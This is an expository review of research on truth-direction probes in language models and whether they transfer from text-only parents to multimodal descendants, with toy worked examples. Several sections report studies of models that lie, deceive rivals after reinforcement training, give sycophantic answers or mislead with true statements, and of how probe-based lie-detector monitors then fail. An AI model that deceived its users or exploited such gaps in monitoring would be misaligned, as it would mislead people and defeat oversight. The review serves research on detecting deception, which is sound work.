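# Do Truthfulness Directions in Language Models Survive Multimodal Training?

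## Truth directions, multimodal training and what survival means

A truth direction is a direction in a language model's internal activations along which true and false statements separate. A researcher can feed sentences such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan" to Vicuna-7B, a text-only chat model, and record the numbers it computes partway through. A few hundred such sentences are enough to fit a probe, a simple classifier that tells true sentences from false ones using only those numbers. The developers of LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about pictures, built it by training Vicuna-7B further on images. The old probe runs on LLaVA-1.5 without modification because both models work with lists of numbers of the same length, but its scores may or may not still track truth.

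In this example, Vicuna-7B is the parent model and LLaVA-1.5 is its multimodal descendant. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2026) calls such a family a lineage. A lineage can have more than two generations, as this one does, because Vicuna-7B is itself a fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B. A parent model can therefore be a raw pretrained model or a chat model. A probe from the grandparent has to still work after more training than a probe from the parent.

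### Activations, probes and steering

All these models are transformers, which split their input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector of numbers, called activations, for each token. A stack of layers then updates the vectors. Each layer adds its result to the vector it receives, so h becomes h + Layer(h). This running total is called the residual stream, a name from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Because layers add, information from an early layer stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. A single vector late in a sentence can therefore carry information about the whole sentence. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) took their vectors from layer 15 of LLaMA-2-13B, at the full stop that ends a statement such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam." Several later studies reuse their true/false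 statements.

Real activation vectors are long. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, worked with models whose vectors have 3,584 to 5,120 entries. Two entries are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a toy parent model gives these activations:

| Statement | Parent's activations | Probe score | Activations with the two entries swapped | Same probe's score |
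|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (3, 1) | 1.5 | (1, 3) | −4.5 |
| Tokyo is in Japan | (5, 3) | 7.5 | (3, 5) | 1.5 |
| Paris is in Japan | (1, 1) | −4.5 | (1, 1) | −4.5 |
| Tokyo is in France | (1, 3) | −4.5 | (3, 1) | 1.5 |

The easiest way to get a direction from such data is the difference of means, also called mean shift or mass mean. The two true statements average (4, 2) and the two false ones (1, 2), so the difference is (3, 0). A linear probe uses a direction w to compute a score, w·x + b. It multiplies each activation in x by its weight in w, sums the products and adds an offset b. With w = (3, 0) and b = −7.5, which puts zero halfway between the two averages, "Paris is in France" scores 3×3 + 0×1 − 7.5 = 1.5 and "Paris is in Japan" scores −4.5. The probe classifies statements with positive scores as true. The second activation doesn't affect the score because its weight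 is 0. Likewise, in thousands of dimensions, movement at right angles to w doesn't change the score. Logistic regression, the common alternative, searches for the weights that best predict the labels and can produce a noticeably different direction from the same data.

Steering uses a direction to change the model's computation. The researcher picks a steering vector v and a strength α, and replaces x with x + αv while the model runs. Adding v = (3, 0) to "Paris is in Japan" with α = 1 moves it from (1, 1) to (4, 1), where the probe gives 4.5, well on the true side. The arithmetic guarantees this rise in the score, so the important test is whether the model's output changes. Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, give an example with colour instead of truth. They took a direction for "red" from the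 text-only Gemma-2-9B and used it to steer PaliGemma2-10B, a multimodal model built on it. They added the direction to the image part of the input at layer 20 while the model processed a yellow-orange picture. As α grew, the model's most probable colour word changed from yellow-orange to orange, and then to red above a strength of about 75.

Most studies grade probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The toy parent's four statements form four pairs of one true and one false statement. The true one scores higher in every pair, so AUROC is 1. AUROC measures only this ranking, but a monitor that raises alarms also needs a working threshold. If 9 were subtracted from every score, the probe would call all four statements false, but AUROC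 would still be 1. Scores shift in real probes too. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* that wrapping statements in a chat format shifts the absolute scores of truth probes, so they report differences between scores. Tsatsos, whose probes detect harmful requests, set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in one collection but between 19% and 34% in a second.

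The last two columns of the table show a more radical failure. Elhage and colleagues note that the residual stream has no privileged basis, meaning that one could rotate the whole space, and every matrix that interacts with it to match, without changing the model's behavior. Swapping the two entries is a simple change of that sort. All the information about truth is still there, but the old probe now scores both Paris statements −4.5 and both Tokyo statements 1.5, so it separates statements by city and its AUROC for truth is 0.5. There is no particular reason to expect fine-tuning to rotate the whole space this way, since it starts from the parent's weights and changes them in small steps. But models that started from different random weights can't be expected to share axes at all.

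### How a text model becomes a multimodal one

A multimodal model usually consists of an image encoder, a connector and a language model. *Learning to Steer* (Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues, 2025) describes this standard design. The encoder turns the picture into a set of vectors, and the connector, often a small neural network, converts them to the width that the language model expects. The resulting visual tokens enter the language model in a row with the text tokens. The language model then runs layer by layer, as it did before, and produces text. PaliGemma2-3B contains Gemma-2-2B in this way, and Idefics3-8B contains Llama-3.1-8B. Gan and colleagues point out that some multimodal models have no text-only parent because their developers trained them on text and images from scratch, so the question of survival does not apply to them.

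Two things can disturb a probe in this construction. The first is further training, which may change the language model's weights so that "Paris is in France" produces different activations in the descendant than in the parent, even without a picture. Some developers freeze the language model's weights for part or all of the training. If the weights never change, a text-only input gives the same activations in both models, so the probe necessarily survives. The second is the visual tokens. Attention, the mechanism by which a transformer moves information between tokens, carries information from them into the vectors of the words that follow. A sentence after a picture therefore has activations that were not in the probe's training data, even if the weights are frozen. Testing a probe on text alone checks only for the effect of the new weights.

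### Truth, honesty and grounding

Suppose the descendant receives a misprinted map that puts Paris in Japan, and outputs "Paris is in Japan." The sentence is false but faithful to the map. Whether it is honest depends only on what the model represents as true.

A statement is true here if it is correct about the world. Marks and Tegmark restrict their work to this sense and distinguish it from related ideas, such as following instructions. If a model is told to answer wrongly and says that Paris is in Egypt, it has followed its instructions, but its statement is still false.

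A model is honest when its statements match what it represents as true. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures this by asking a model about a fact neutrally, to establish its belief, and then putting it in a situation that rewards a false answer. It counts a lie when the statement contradicts the belief and an inaccuracy when the belief contradicts the facts, so a model that sincerely repeats an error is inaccurate but not lying. Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with training compute (rank correlation 0.87) while honesty fell (−0.60), so testing one is a poor substitute for testing the other. Researchers must stipulate what counts as a model's belief. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) uses the stance that the default assistant consistently takes when it has no incentive to lie, and defines lying, even in role-play, as departing from that stance.

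According to *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on any one of five types of truth generalise to the other four, but do poorly on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, and on cases where a true answer goes against the user's expectation of a falsehood. Researchers disagree about what truth probes detect, even in text-only models.

Grounding is agreement between a statement and the image or text the model received. Choi and colleagues study grounding by asking whether parts of a model faithfully use the given context or merely retrieve stored knowledge. Most work on multimodal hallucination also concerns grounding, as when a model mentions a dog that isn't in the photograph. For a claim about the picture itself, correctness and grounding are the same, because "There is a dog in the photograph" is true only if the photograph shows a dog.

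The literature does not distinguish truth from honesty, so a reader has to check what each study measured. For instance, in *Why Representation Engineering Works*, Tian, Lyu and colleagues (2025) look for an "honesty" direction in Idefics2-8B, a multimodal model, by prompting it to describe a picture as an honest and as a dishonest person would. They define honesty as producing factually accurate and truthful responses, so their definition includes truth. They also extract the direction from the multimodal model, so it is not evidence that a direction from a text-only parent survived multimodal training.

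### Five senses of survival

"The truth direction survives multimodal training" can mean at least five things. From the strongest to the weakest:

1. The same vector still steers. A researcher computes v in the parent, adds αv to the descendant's activations, and the descendant's output changes in the way the parent's did.
2. The same probe works on claims about images. The parent's w and b, untouched, separate correct from incorrect statements about a picture in the descendant's input.
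3. The same probe works on text. The descendant gets sentences like those in the probe's training set, with no picture, and the parent's probe still separates true from false.
4. The probe works after alignment. The researcher first fits a map between the two models' activation spaces, typically on sentences that need no truth labels, and uses it to carry the probe across.
5. Only a newly trained probe works. The descendant's activations separate true from false, but along a direction that nobody could have got from the parent's probe.

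Unchanged transfer means using a probe or vector with no refitting and no map, while aligned transfer adds a map. A native probe is trained on the same model it is tested on, and it is the baseline for judging a transferred probe. A transferred probe with an AUROC of 0.80 is nearly intact if the native probe reaches 0.82, but has lost a good deal if the native probe reaches 0.99. Many probes first subtract an average from each activation and divide by its typical spread. "No refitting" includes keeping the parent's averages and spreads, as Tsatsos does, because recomputing them on the descendant gives the probe some help.

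The order of the list is rough, and success on one item does not guarantee success on every item below it. This is clearest for steering. A direction can classify statements accurately without steering the model well, because a probe needs only a direction that correlates with truth, while steering also requires later layers to use that direction. Marks and Tegmark measured both in LLaMA-2-13B. They took directions from statements about cities, added them to false statements about Spanish words, and scored the effect on a scale where 0 means no change in the model's verdict and 1 means it labelled the false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true statements. The difference-of-means direction scored 0.77. The logistic regression direction scored only 0.13, although it was about equally accurate as a classifier.

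A direction's effect on a model's answers also doesn't show that it represents truth. In the same experiment, a direction derived from likely and unlikely endings of ordinary text, without truth labels, scored 0.70, yet as a truth probe it does worse than chance on some of the other datasets of statements. If a vector from a parent model changes a descendant's answers, it could therefore represent either truth or something that happens to correlate with truth in the test questions.

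A probe that works on text may still fail on images, both because the input includes visual tokens and because the property being probed changes from truth about the world to truth about a picture. Marks and Tegmark suggest that some models represent "close association", such as that between Beijing and China, in the layers where one looks for truth. A probe that had learned association would still work for cities and countries in the descendant. It would be no use for "the cup is to the left of the plate", because neither arrangement is more familiar and only the picture can settle it. Even a probe that tracked truth about the world would have a problem with the misprinted map, because its training on the parent doesn't determine whether its output should match the map or the actual geography.

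The evidence from aligned models has gaps too. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, moved probes between text models from four families, using a rotation they fitted on 600 unlabelled sentences. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, difference-of-means probes reached an AUROC of 0.82 after the move, against 0.87 for native ones. That is a decent result for reading a model's states, but their preliminary attempts to write the rotated states back into a running model failed the criteria they had set in advance. Transfer with alignment is also little guide to transfer without it. In the toy model, the old probe is perfect if the swapped entries are swapped back and worthless otherwise.

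A successful native probe is the weakest evidence that a truth direction survived. It shows that a linear classifier can pick up the information, which would also be true if training had destroyed the parent's direction and built a new one. This is easy to miss when a study compares where the information sits in two models. Choi and colleagues train a new probe on each attention head (one of the parallel units that move information between tokens) in the parent and the descendant, and find that the same heads tend to score well in both. That is a real form of inheritance, but because the probes are trained separately, they can be equally accurate and still point in different directions.

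A parent's probe that gets an AUROC of 0.1 on the descendant still separates true from false quite well, but with the sign reversed. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), which studies probes on models instructed to deceive, warns that a below-chance score alone does not show that truth was lost. It recommends scoring one frozen direction across all conditions and reporting it beside refitted probes. The same comparison can be made between a parent and its descendant. If the parent's frozen probe fails and one refitted on the descendant succeeds, the direction moved. If both fail, the information may be gone, or it may have taken a form that no linear probe can find.

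Measuring the angle between the two models' directions is no substitute for testing the old probe on the new model. Tsatsos found that further text-only training turned the direction for harmful requests by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the old probes' AUROC on the collection they were trained for changed by no more than 0.027. Sturgeon and colleagues found a larger turn when they trained a model into broad misbehaviour, with an angle of about 55 degrees (a cosine of about 0.58) between the truth directions before and after. They gave each modified model its own probe as a precaution, but the old probes showed the same effect at equal or greater size.

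### Why it matters for monitoring

Developers and auditors would like to use probes as monitors, because a probe needs only one multiplication per input and can detect information that the model's output does not reveal. One parent model may have a dozen descendants, and fitting a new probe for each requires collecting labelled examples and extracting activations again. Researchers already reuse probes across related models. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) fits truth probes to an unmodified model on 1,600 statements, applies them unchanged to fine-tuned versions of that model, and separately checks for what it calls probe drift.

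Without such a check, a failed probe is hard to notice, because it still produces scores when its direction no longer tracks truth. In the toy example, the scores after the swap were −4.5 and 1.5. The parent had also produced both values, so someone watching only the scores would not have noticed that the monitor was sorting sentences by city. Labelled examples from the descendant expose the failure. Anyone who has enough of them can usually train a native probe as well, and Alpman and Altun recommend doing so when the original training texts are still available. They consider transferred probes useful mainly when those texts have been deleted, are private or belong to another company.

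Researchers have little practical reason to rely on an old probe for true and false sentences about cities, since those sentences are public and easy to obtain. For multimodal inputs, Gan and colleagues note that the matched pairs of examples used to build steering vectors may not be readily available, and the same shortage would make native probes harder to train. Reuse would therefore save the most work on images, but that is also where the parent model's own data gives the least assurance that the old probe still works.

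## What truth directions in text-only models measure

Researchers find a truth direction by comparing a model's activations on true and false sentences, so the direction may reflect anything that differs between the two groups. The true sentences may also be more probable, more familiar or closer to what a user expects. If the direction tracks one of those properties instead, its survival through multimodal training is not evidence that the model represents truth.

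### Marks and Tegmark's tests

Marks and Tegmark designed their 2023 experiments to rule out such alternatives. They used fixed templates to write short, uncontroversial statements about topics such as which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means, or whether one number is larger than another. They also made versions with "not" and versions that join two claims with "and" or "or". A control set called "likely" consists of ordinary text with no factual claims, ending with either the most probable next token according to LLaMA-13B or the 100th most probable.

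Marks and Tegmark used patching, which means copying activations from one run of a model into another, to find where LLaMA-2-13B stores a statement's truth. They gave the model two labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:" and recorded how strongly it favoured TRUE over FALSE. They then ran the prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, which makes the statement true, and copied the activations from that run into the Chicago run, one token and one layer at a time. Three groups of activations pushed the output towards TRUE. The first, at the city's name, probably encodes the city. The second encodes the answer the model is about to give. The third is at the statement's last word and full stop, by which point the model has processed the whole claim, so they took their probes' inputs from there.

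The probes transferred well in the larger models. In LLaMA-2-13B and 70B, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers classified the statements about Spanish words with more than 95% accuracy, although the two sets share almost no vocabulary. Probability can't explain this transfer. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, although it makes the sentence false. Truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 across the plain Spanish statements, but −0.89 across the negated ones. Probes trained on the "likely" set did worse than chance especially on sets with such a negative correlation.

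Marks and Tegmark also explain why steering with two accurate probes can have such different effects. Suppose truth lies along one direction and another feature, such as topic, lies along a direction that isn't perpendicular to it. Logistic regression tilts its weights away from the topic direction to reduce interference. The tilted probe classifies well, but adding its weights to an activation doesn't move the activation along the model's own truth direction. The difference of means, θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, isn't tilted this way. One can still correct for interference when classifying an activation x by scoring it with θ·Σ⁻¹x, where Σ is the covariance of activations around their class means, and use θ alone for steering.

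In LLaMA-2-13B, the difference of means scored 0.77 and logistic regression 0.13, on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (full effect), a gap that fits this account. In LLaMA-2-70B the gap almost disappeared, at 0.58 against 0.55. For the opposite change, from true to false, logistic regression scored slightly higher in the larger model, at 0.99 against 0.89. How well a direction steers therefore depends on the model as well as the method, even within one family.

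These experiments are good evidence that the larger LLaMA-2 models have a direction for something more abstract than word probability, but they don't show what that something is. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed", because every statement in the curated datasets is uncontroversial.

### Negated statements

The best-known failure of truth probes is on negated statements. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probe, a small neural network, for a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model. They trained it on plain statements about six topics and tested it on scientific facts, where it was 82.6% accurate using the model's last layer. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 40.8%, worse than guessing. They then added the plain scientific facts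 and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data, but accuracy on the negated facts rose only to 52.6%, or 60.1% at the best of the three layers they tried. They concluded that the probe had learned a feature that correlates with truth in plain statements but not elsewhere.

Close association, such as that between Paris and France, would behave like this. Associated pairs appear in the true plain statements but in the false negated ones, such as "Paris is not in France", so a probe that relies on association gets the negated statements backwards.

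As a remedy, Marks and Tegmark propose training on statements together with their opposites, so that association occurs equally often in true and false examples and cannot help tell them apart. Adding negated city statements to plain ones improved transfer, mostly because the new probes could also classify negated statements about Spanish words. In LLaMA-2-13B, it also raised the steering score from 0.77 to 0.85. But adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" ones reduced the steering score from 0.71 to 0.26, although the resulting probes classified the same negated statements about Spanish words more accurately. Marks and Tegmark had no explanation for this.

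The remedy may have worked for them and hardly at all for Levinstein and Herrmann because the two pairs of researchers used different models, statements, layers and probes. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that the model matters most. They trained four kinds of probe on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes transferred on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, on four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six in the chat version of Llama-3.1-70B. From the chat version of Llama-2-13B upwards, the kind of probe made little difference. The trend is suggestive, but Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, and 0.5 is the score expected from guessing.

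Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) offer a geometric explanation in *Truth is Universal*. They find that true and false statements separate within a plane spanned by two directions. The general direction separates true from false statements whether or not they contain "not". The polarity direction also separates them, but the order of true and false reverses when a statement is negated. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns a mixture of the two directions, and it fails on negated statements if the polarity component is large enough. Their detector uses simple statements to estimate the two directions separately. According to a summary of the paper, it recognised lies that models told in more realistic scenarios with 95% accuracy, compared with 79% for logistic regression. The general direction might itself be a combination of other features, according to a reply to a reader's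 question below that summary.

The mixture also changes from layer to layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on plain city statements at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on statements of the same kind. But between layers 4 and 10, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning they scored the false statement above the true one in nearly every pair. In the middle layers, probes trained on the same plain statements worked on both plain and negated ones. At layer 7, the polarity direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about a third, and in later layers the general direction accounted for the larger share.

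Poulis and colleagues therefore think that the two-dimensional plane is a stage in the model's processing, not a fixed property of how it represents truth. Bao and colleagues probed Llama-3.1-8B at about layer 12, so this result may also explain some of the failures they attribute to weaker models. Reusing a probe is difficult in practice because a probe from layer 7 and one from layer 20 can both score perfectly on plain statements while measuring different things.

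### Transfer between tasks

Negation changes one word. Moving from trivia to arithmetic changes much more, and here researchers have reached nearly opposite conclusions.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, had Qwen 2.5 7B answer questions from seven collections covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. Another language model marked the answers, and the researchers trained probes to predict from the last token's activations whether an answer was right. Probes trained on any one of three collections of factual questions also worked on the other two. For most other pairs of training and test collections, the probes lost a substantial part of their accuracy.

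The probes' directions were also dissimilar. Most pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. "Orthogonal" is a strong word for this, since a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, in which a penalty forces most weights to zero, and found that most pairs shared less than 15% of their active dimensions. Cosine similarity had a correlation of 0.59 with success in transfer, so it explained only about a third of the variation in transfer. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* also found ordinary cosines near zero for some pairs of probes that transfer almost perfectly. Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which gives more weight to directions along which the activations vary more, predicts transfer much better.

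Azizian and colleagues found that more varied training data did not solve the problem. A probe trained on six tasks still did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that task. The best weighted combination of the six separate directions also fell substantially short, even when the researchers chose the weights using labelled answers from the seventh task. A more complex probe made of 16 small neural networks did no better than a linear one. With an ordinary threshold, probes applied to a new task accepted 34% of wrong answers on average, and at least 69% in the worst fifth of cases. The most cautious method of setting the threshold reduced the average to 9%, but the probes then accepted only 24% of right answers.

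Bao and colleagues saw much better transfer in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained probes on simple factual statements and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and on TriviaQA, the trivia collection Azizian and colleagues also used. On MMLU, these probes generally beat probes trained on MMLU itself. On TriviaQA, 55.3% of the model's sampled answers were correct, and keeping only the roughly four fifths that the probe classified as true raised this to 64.1%. To check that the probes weren't creating the structure they found, Bao and colleagues repeated the basic test on a copy of the model with random weights, and AUROC fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58.

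They also tested grounding by supplying a text and asking whether an answer or summary agreed with it. Probes trained on plain facts still did better than chance, which is encouraging for multimodal models, where the supplied material is a picture. But the passages in the question-answering tests mostly describe the real world, so an answer that agrees with the passage is usually also true. These tests therefore can't show whether the probes detected agreement with the passage or with the world.

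The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both found transfer among tasks that mainly require recalling a fact, and Azizian and colleagues saw the worst failures in specialised biology and mathematics. The studies also differ in their training data. Bao and colleagues trained their probes on statements the model had not written, while Azizian and colleagues used the model's own answers, from which probes could also learn signs that the model was unsure.

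Poulis and colleagues varied the amount of computation more systematically. In one of their tasks, each statement lists five cities and states how many are in a certain country. The model can recall where each city is but has to keep a count. A probe trained on an easier version with two cities scored an AUROC of 0.57 on this task, while one trained on the task itself scored 0.82. But probes trained on single-operation sums, such as 37 + 15 = 52, averaged 0.96 on statements about cities at layer 25. The number of intermediate steps therefore seems to matter more than the topic, although the harder statements are also longer, and Poulis and colleagues could not exclude an effect of length.

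The wording of the prompt can also change the truth direction. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a statement, the best direction for simple facts became almost perpendicular to the one for the bare statement, and probes trained on bare statements lost accuracy sharply at some layers. A question about a picture differs from a bare statement in the same way, so a probe from the parent model could fail on it because of the question rather than the picture or the new weights.

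*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) describes earlier work that falls between these positions. That work found that probes transfer among similar tasks but fail across different ones, and concluded that models have several distinct notions of truthfulness. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked whether one boundary could separate correct from incorrect outputs across tasks. According to *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, their probes trained on single datasets lost about 25% of their accuracy on new data, but training on more than 40 datasets gave good transfer across tasks.

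### General and specific directions together

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* proposes that a model can have some directions that separate true from false in every domain, others that do so in only one, and many in between. A probe that fails to transfer to a new domain may have picked up a domain-specific direction even though a general one exists.

The study's main experiments use Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and five types of truth. Definitional statements, such as "A triangle has three sides", are true by the meaning of their words. Empirical statements are about the world, logical ones about inference, and fictional ones about stories, such as whether Peter Pan can fly. Ethical items are about whether an action is generally considered wrong. Gemini-3-Pro wrote the statements for the first four types, and the researchers removed poor or ambiguous ones by hand. Some false versions add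 "not" and others change numbers or names, so that a probe cannot rely on one sign of falsehood.

Two further datasets concern lying. For sycophantic lies, the researchers first asked the model science and mathematics exam questions to establish its own answers. They then repeated each question with a message from a supposed expert, such as a physics professor, who named a preferred answer. If the model switched to the expert's answer, they labelled the reply a lie. This happened 8.5% of the time. In the matching honest example, the same expert preferred the model's original answer.

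In the expectation-inverted dataset, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. A true statement then goes against what the user expects, so the researchers label true statements as lies and false ones as honest. A probe that tracked only factual truth would rank the examples backwards and score near 0, while one that tracked only the user's expectation would score near 1.

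Within each domain, probes were nearly perfect, with AUROC above 0.95. They transferred among the five types of truth but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying, so in the inverted case they followed neither factual truth nor expectation consistently. Probes trained on the inverted data scored about 0.28 on the ordinary types of truth, which means they ranked true and false statements partly in reverse. A single probe trained on all the domains together did about as well on each as the best separate probes. At least one direction therefore works in every domain, but probes trained on ordinary facts don't find it.

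To show that domain-specific directions also exist, the researchers trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this. Accuracy for the first general direction ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on a scenario about insider trading. After removing the directions that several domains shared, they could still train accurate probes for single domains, but most of these probes performed close to chance on other domains.

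Another experiment erased everything that a linear probe could use to recognise one type of truth. Probes for the other types remained perfect in their own domains but no longer transferred to some of the others. In a mathematical model of these losses, most of the shared information lay in directions common to three to six domains, and few directions were fully general or fully specific.

Even the general direction has two possible interpretations. Azizian and colleagues also trained one probe on all of their tasks, and it did only slightly worse than the separate probes. A probe that summed the separate probes' weights did about equally well. They argue that this could only happen if the separate directions hardly interfered with one another, and they take it as evidence for many geometries of truth. The Spectrum study takes the success of joint training as evidence for a general direction.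 A single vector can fit both descriptions, because the sum of several specific directions is itself a direction and may separate true from false in each of their domains.

Steering gives some support to the idea that the general direction is such a sum. Spectrum steered Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions, each with a correct answer and a wrong one of the same kind, such as two people's names. It measured how much steering changed the correct answer's log-probability relative to the wrong one's. Domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. The odds of the correct answer over the wrong one therefore rose by about 5% with the domain-specific directions and fell by about 7% with the general one. Spectrum suggests that a probe may detect a combination of specific directions, while only the specific directions themselves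 affect the output.

These effects are small, and they mostly reinforced answers the model already favoured. The comparison also gives the specific directions an advantage, because the test uses factual questions and many of the directions came from factual statements. The specific direction for sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. Marks and Tegmark's larger effects were also inconsistent, since broader training data improved steering with city statements but weakened it with number comparisons. These results suggest that a direction that works well for detection across many domains may still be a poor choice for steering in any one of them.

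### True answers and expected answers

The expectation-inverted data separate the true answer from the answer the task calls for. For ordinary questions, the two are the same. If they are the same in all of a probe's training data, the data cannot show which one the probe has learned. *The Truth Was Never Gone* calls this perfect aliasing and studies it with a game. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the bit and tell a rival the opposite value.

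Suppose a toy model's first activation equals the true bit and its second equals twice the expected answer:

| Request | True answer | Expected answer | Activations | Score of probe from ally rows | Score of probe from all rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally, bit is 1 | 1 | 1 | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Ally, bit is 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Rival, bit is 1 | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Rival, bit is 0 | 0 | 1 | (0, 2) | 4 | 0 |

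The difference of means on the ally rows alone is (1, 2) − (0, 0) = (1, 2). The resulting probe ranks the ally rows perfectly. On the rival rows, it gives 1 when the bit is 1 and 4 when the bit is 0, so its AUROC is 0 for truth and 1 for the expected answer. These two AUROCs always add up to 1 on the rival rows, because there the expected answer is the opposite of the true one.

This outcome depended on the size of the second activation as well as on the labels. If the second activation were half the expected answer instead of twice it, the same method would give the direction (1, 0.5). The rival rows would then score 1 and 0.25, which ranks them correctly by truth. The training labels and the perfect result on ally rows would be unchanged.

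Adding the rival rows solves the problem. The average activations are then (1, 1) when the bit is 1 and (0, 1) when it is 0, so their difference is (1, 0), which ignores the second activation. Training on negated statements is the same fix, with association corresponding to the expected answer and the word "not" to the rival.

The study found the same reversal in a real model. A version of Gemma-2-9B, trained by reinforcement learning to deceive rivals, answered falsely on every rival request in the test. Probes trained on its ally requests had an average AUROC of 0.006 for truth on the rival requests at the final layer. Probes trained on both kinds of request scored 1.000, so a linear probe could still recover the true bit. These probes had about twice as many training examples, so the improvement may not come entirely from separating the two labels.

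Some probes trained on ally requests did not reverse. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, such probes scored 0.815 and 0.969. Further testing on ally requests could not have distinguished two probes for Llama-3.1-8B. Both classified held-out ally requests perfectly, but on the same rival requests one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

The prompt states the secret bit in these experiments, so the successful probes might only detect a copy of it. In another version, the model has to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. With Gemma-2-9B under instructions to deceive rivals, probes trained on both kinds of request were at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 later. That delay is hard to explain by copying. When the researcher used the directions for steering, the one that worked better as a probe again had less effect on the model's answers.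 At layer 32 of the instructed model, when the bit was 1, the direction from both kinds of request moved the rate of truthful answers to rivals only between 0.37 and 0.52. The direction from ally requests moved it between 0.16 and 0.93, though this could reflect a push towards one particular answer rather than a change in what the model represents as true.

Even a probe that had learned only truth would miss deception that involves no false statements. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some reliably deceive in this way, using misleading statements.

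### What further training can change

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* also compares chat models with their pretrained base models. The researchers trained probes in each model on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements, then tested them on sycophantic lies. AUROC was lower in the chat model than in the base model, at 0.62 versus 0.74 for Llama-70B and 0.59 versus 0.74 for Llama-8B. Training a model to be an assistant apparently made it represent sycophantic lies less like other kinds of falsehood.

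These results concern the relation between two kinds of truthfulness inside each model. They don't show how well a base model's probe works on its chat version without refitting, because the researchers trained separate probes for the base and chat models. The finding is also somewhat fragile, since in two pairs of Qwen models the drop appeared only with a stronger penalty on large probe weights than the study used for its main results.

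Lie detectors seem to do worse on models trained to lie than on models told to lie. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested detectors on 31 open models told to lie, and the detectors worked better on more capable models. On 13 reasoning models trained to lie, every detector that used activations or output probabilities did much worse. This doesn't show that the truth directions moved, since trained lies may differ from prompted ones in other ways.

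Chat training, training to lie and multimodal training are different interventions, so they may change different directions. But the results from text-only models make it unlikely that a parent model has a single truth direction that multimodal training must either preserve or destroy as a whole. A probe's direction is probably a blend of general truth, truth in particular domains and properties such as association or the expected answer, in proportions that depend on the training sentences, the layer and the prompt. Multimodal training could preserve some of these components and alter others, so a probe trained on statements about cities might still work perfectly on such statements in the descendant even if the directions that matter for counting or for resisting a user's pressure had changed.

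## What multimodal training changes inside the language model

How far multimodal training changes a language model's weights depends on which parts of the system the developers train at each stage.

### Training stages

Most developers train multimodal models in at least two stages. First they freeze the image encoder and the language model and train only the connector, until the language model can use its output. Then they train the language model itself to answer questions and follow instructions about pictures, which is called visual instruction tuning. *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models* (2024) describes this as the standard approach. The connector stage doesn't change the language model's weights, so any change in how the model processes plain text must come from the second stage or later.

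Multimodal training has many variants, which differ in the parts of the model they train at each stage. *SpatialBoost* (2026) keeps the vision encoder frozen during instruction tuning, then adds a third stage that trains the encoder on spatial reasoning. That stage changes the visual tokens, so it could alter a probe's scores on pictures even if the language model's weights stayed fixed. *Attention Guided Alignment in Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses four stages and trains the entire model only in the last.

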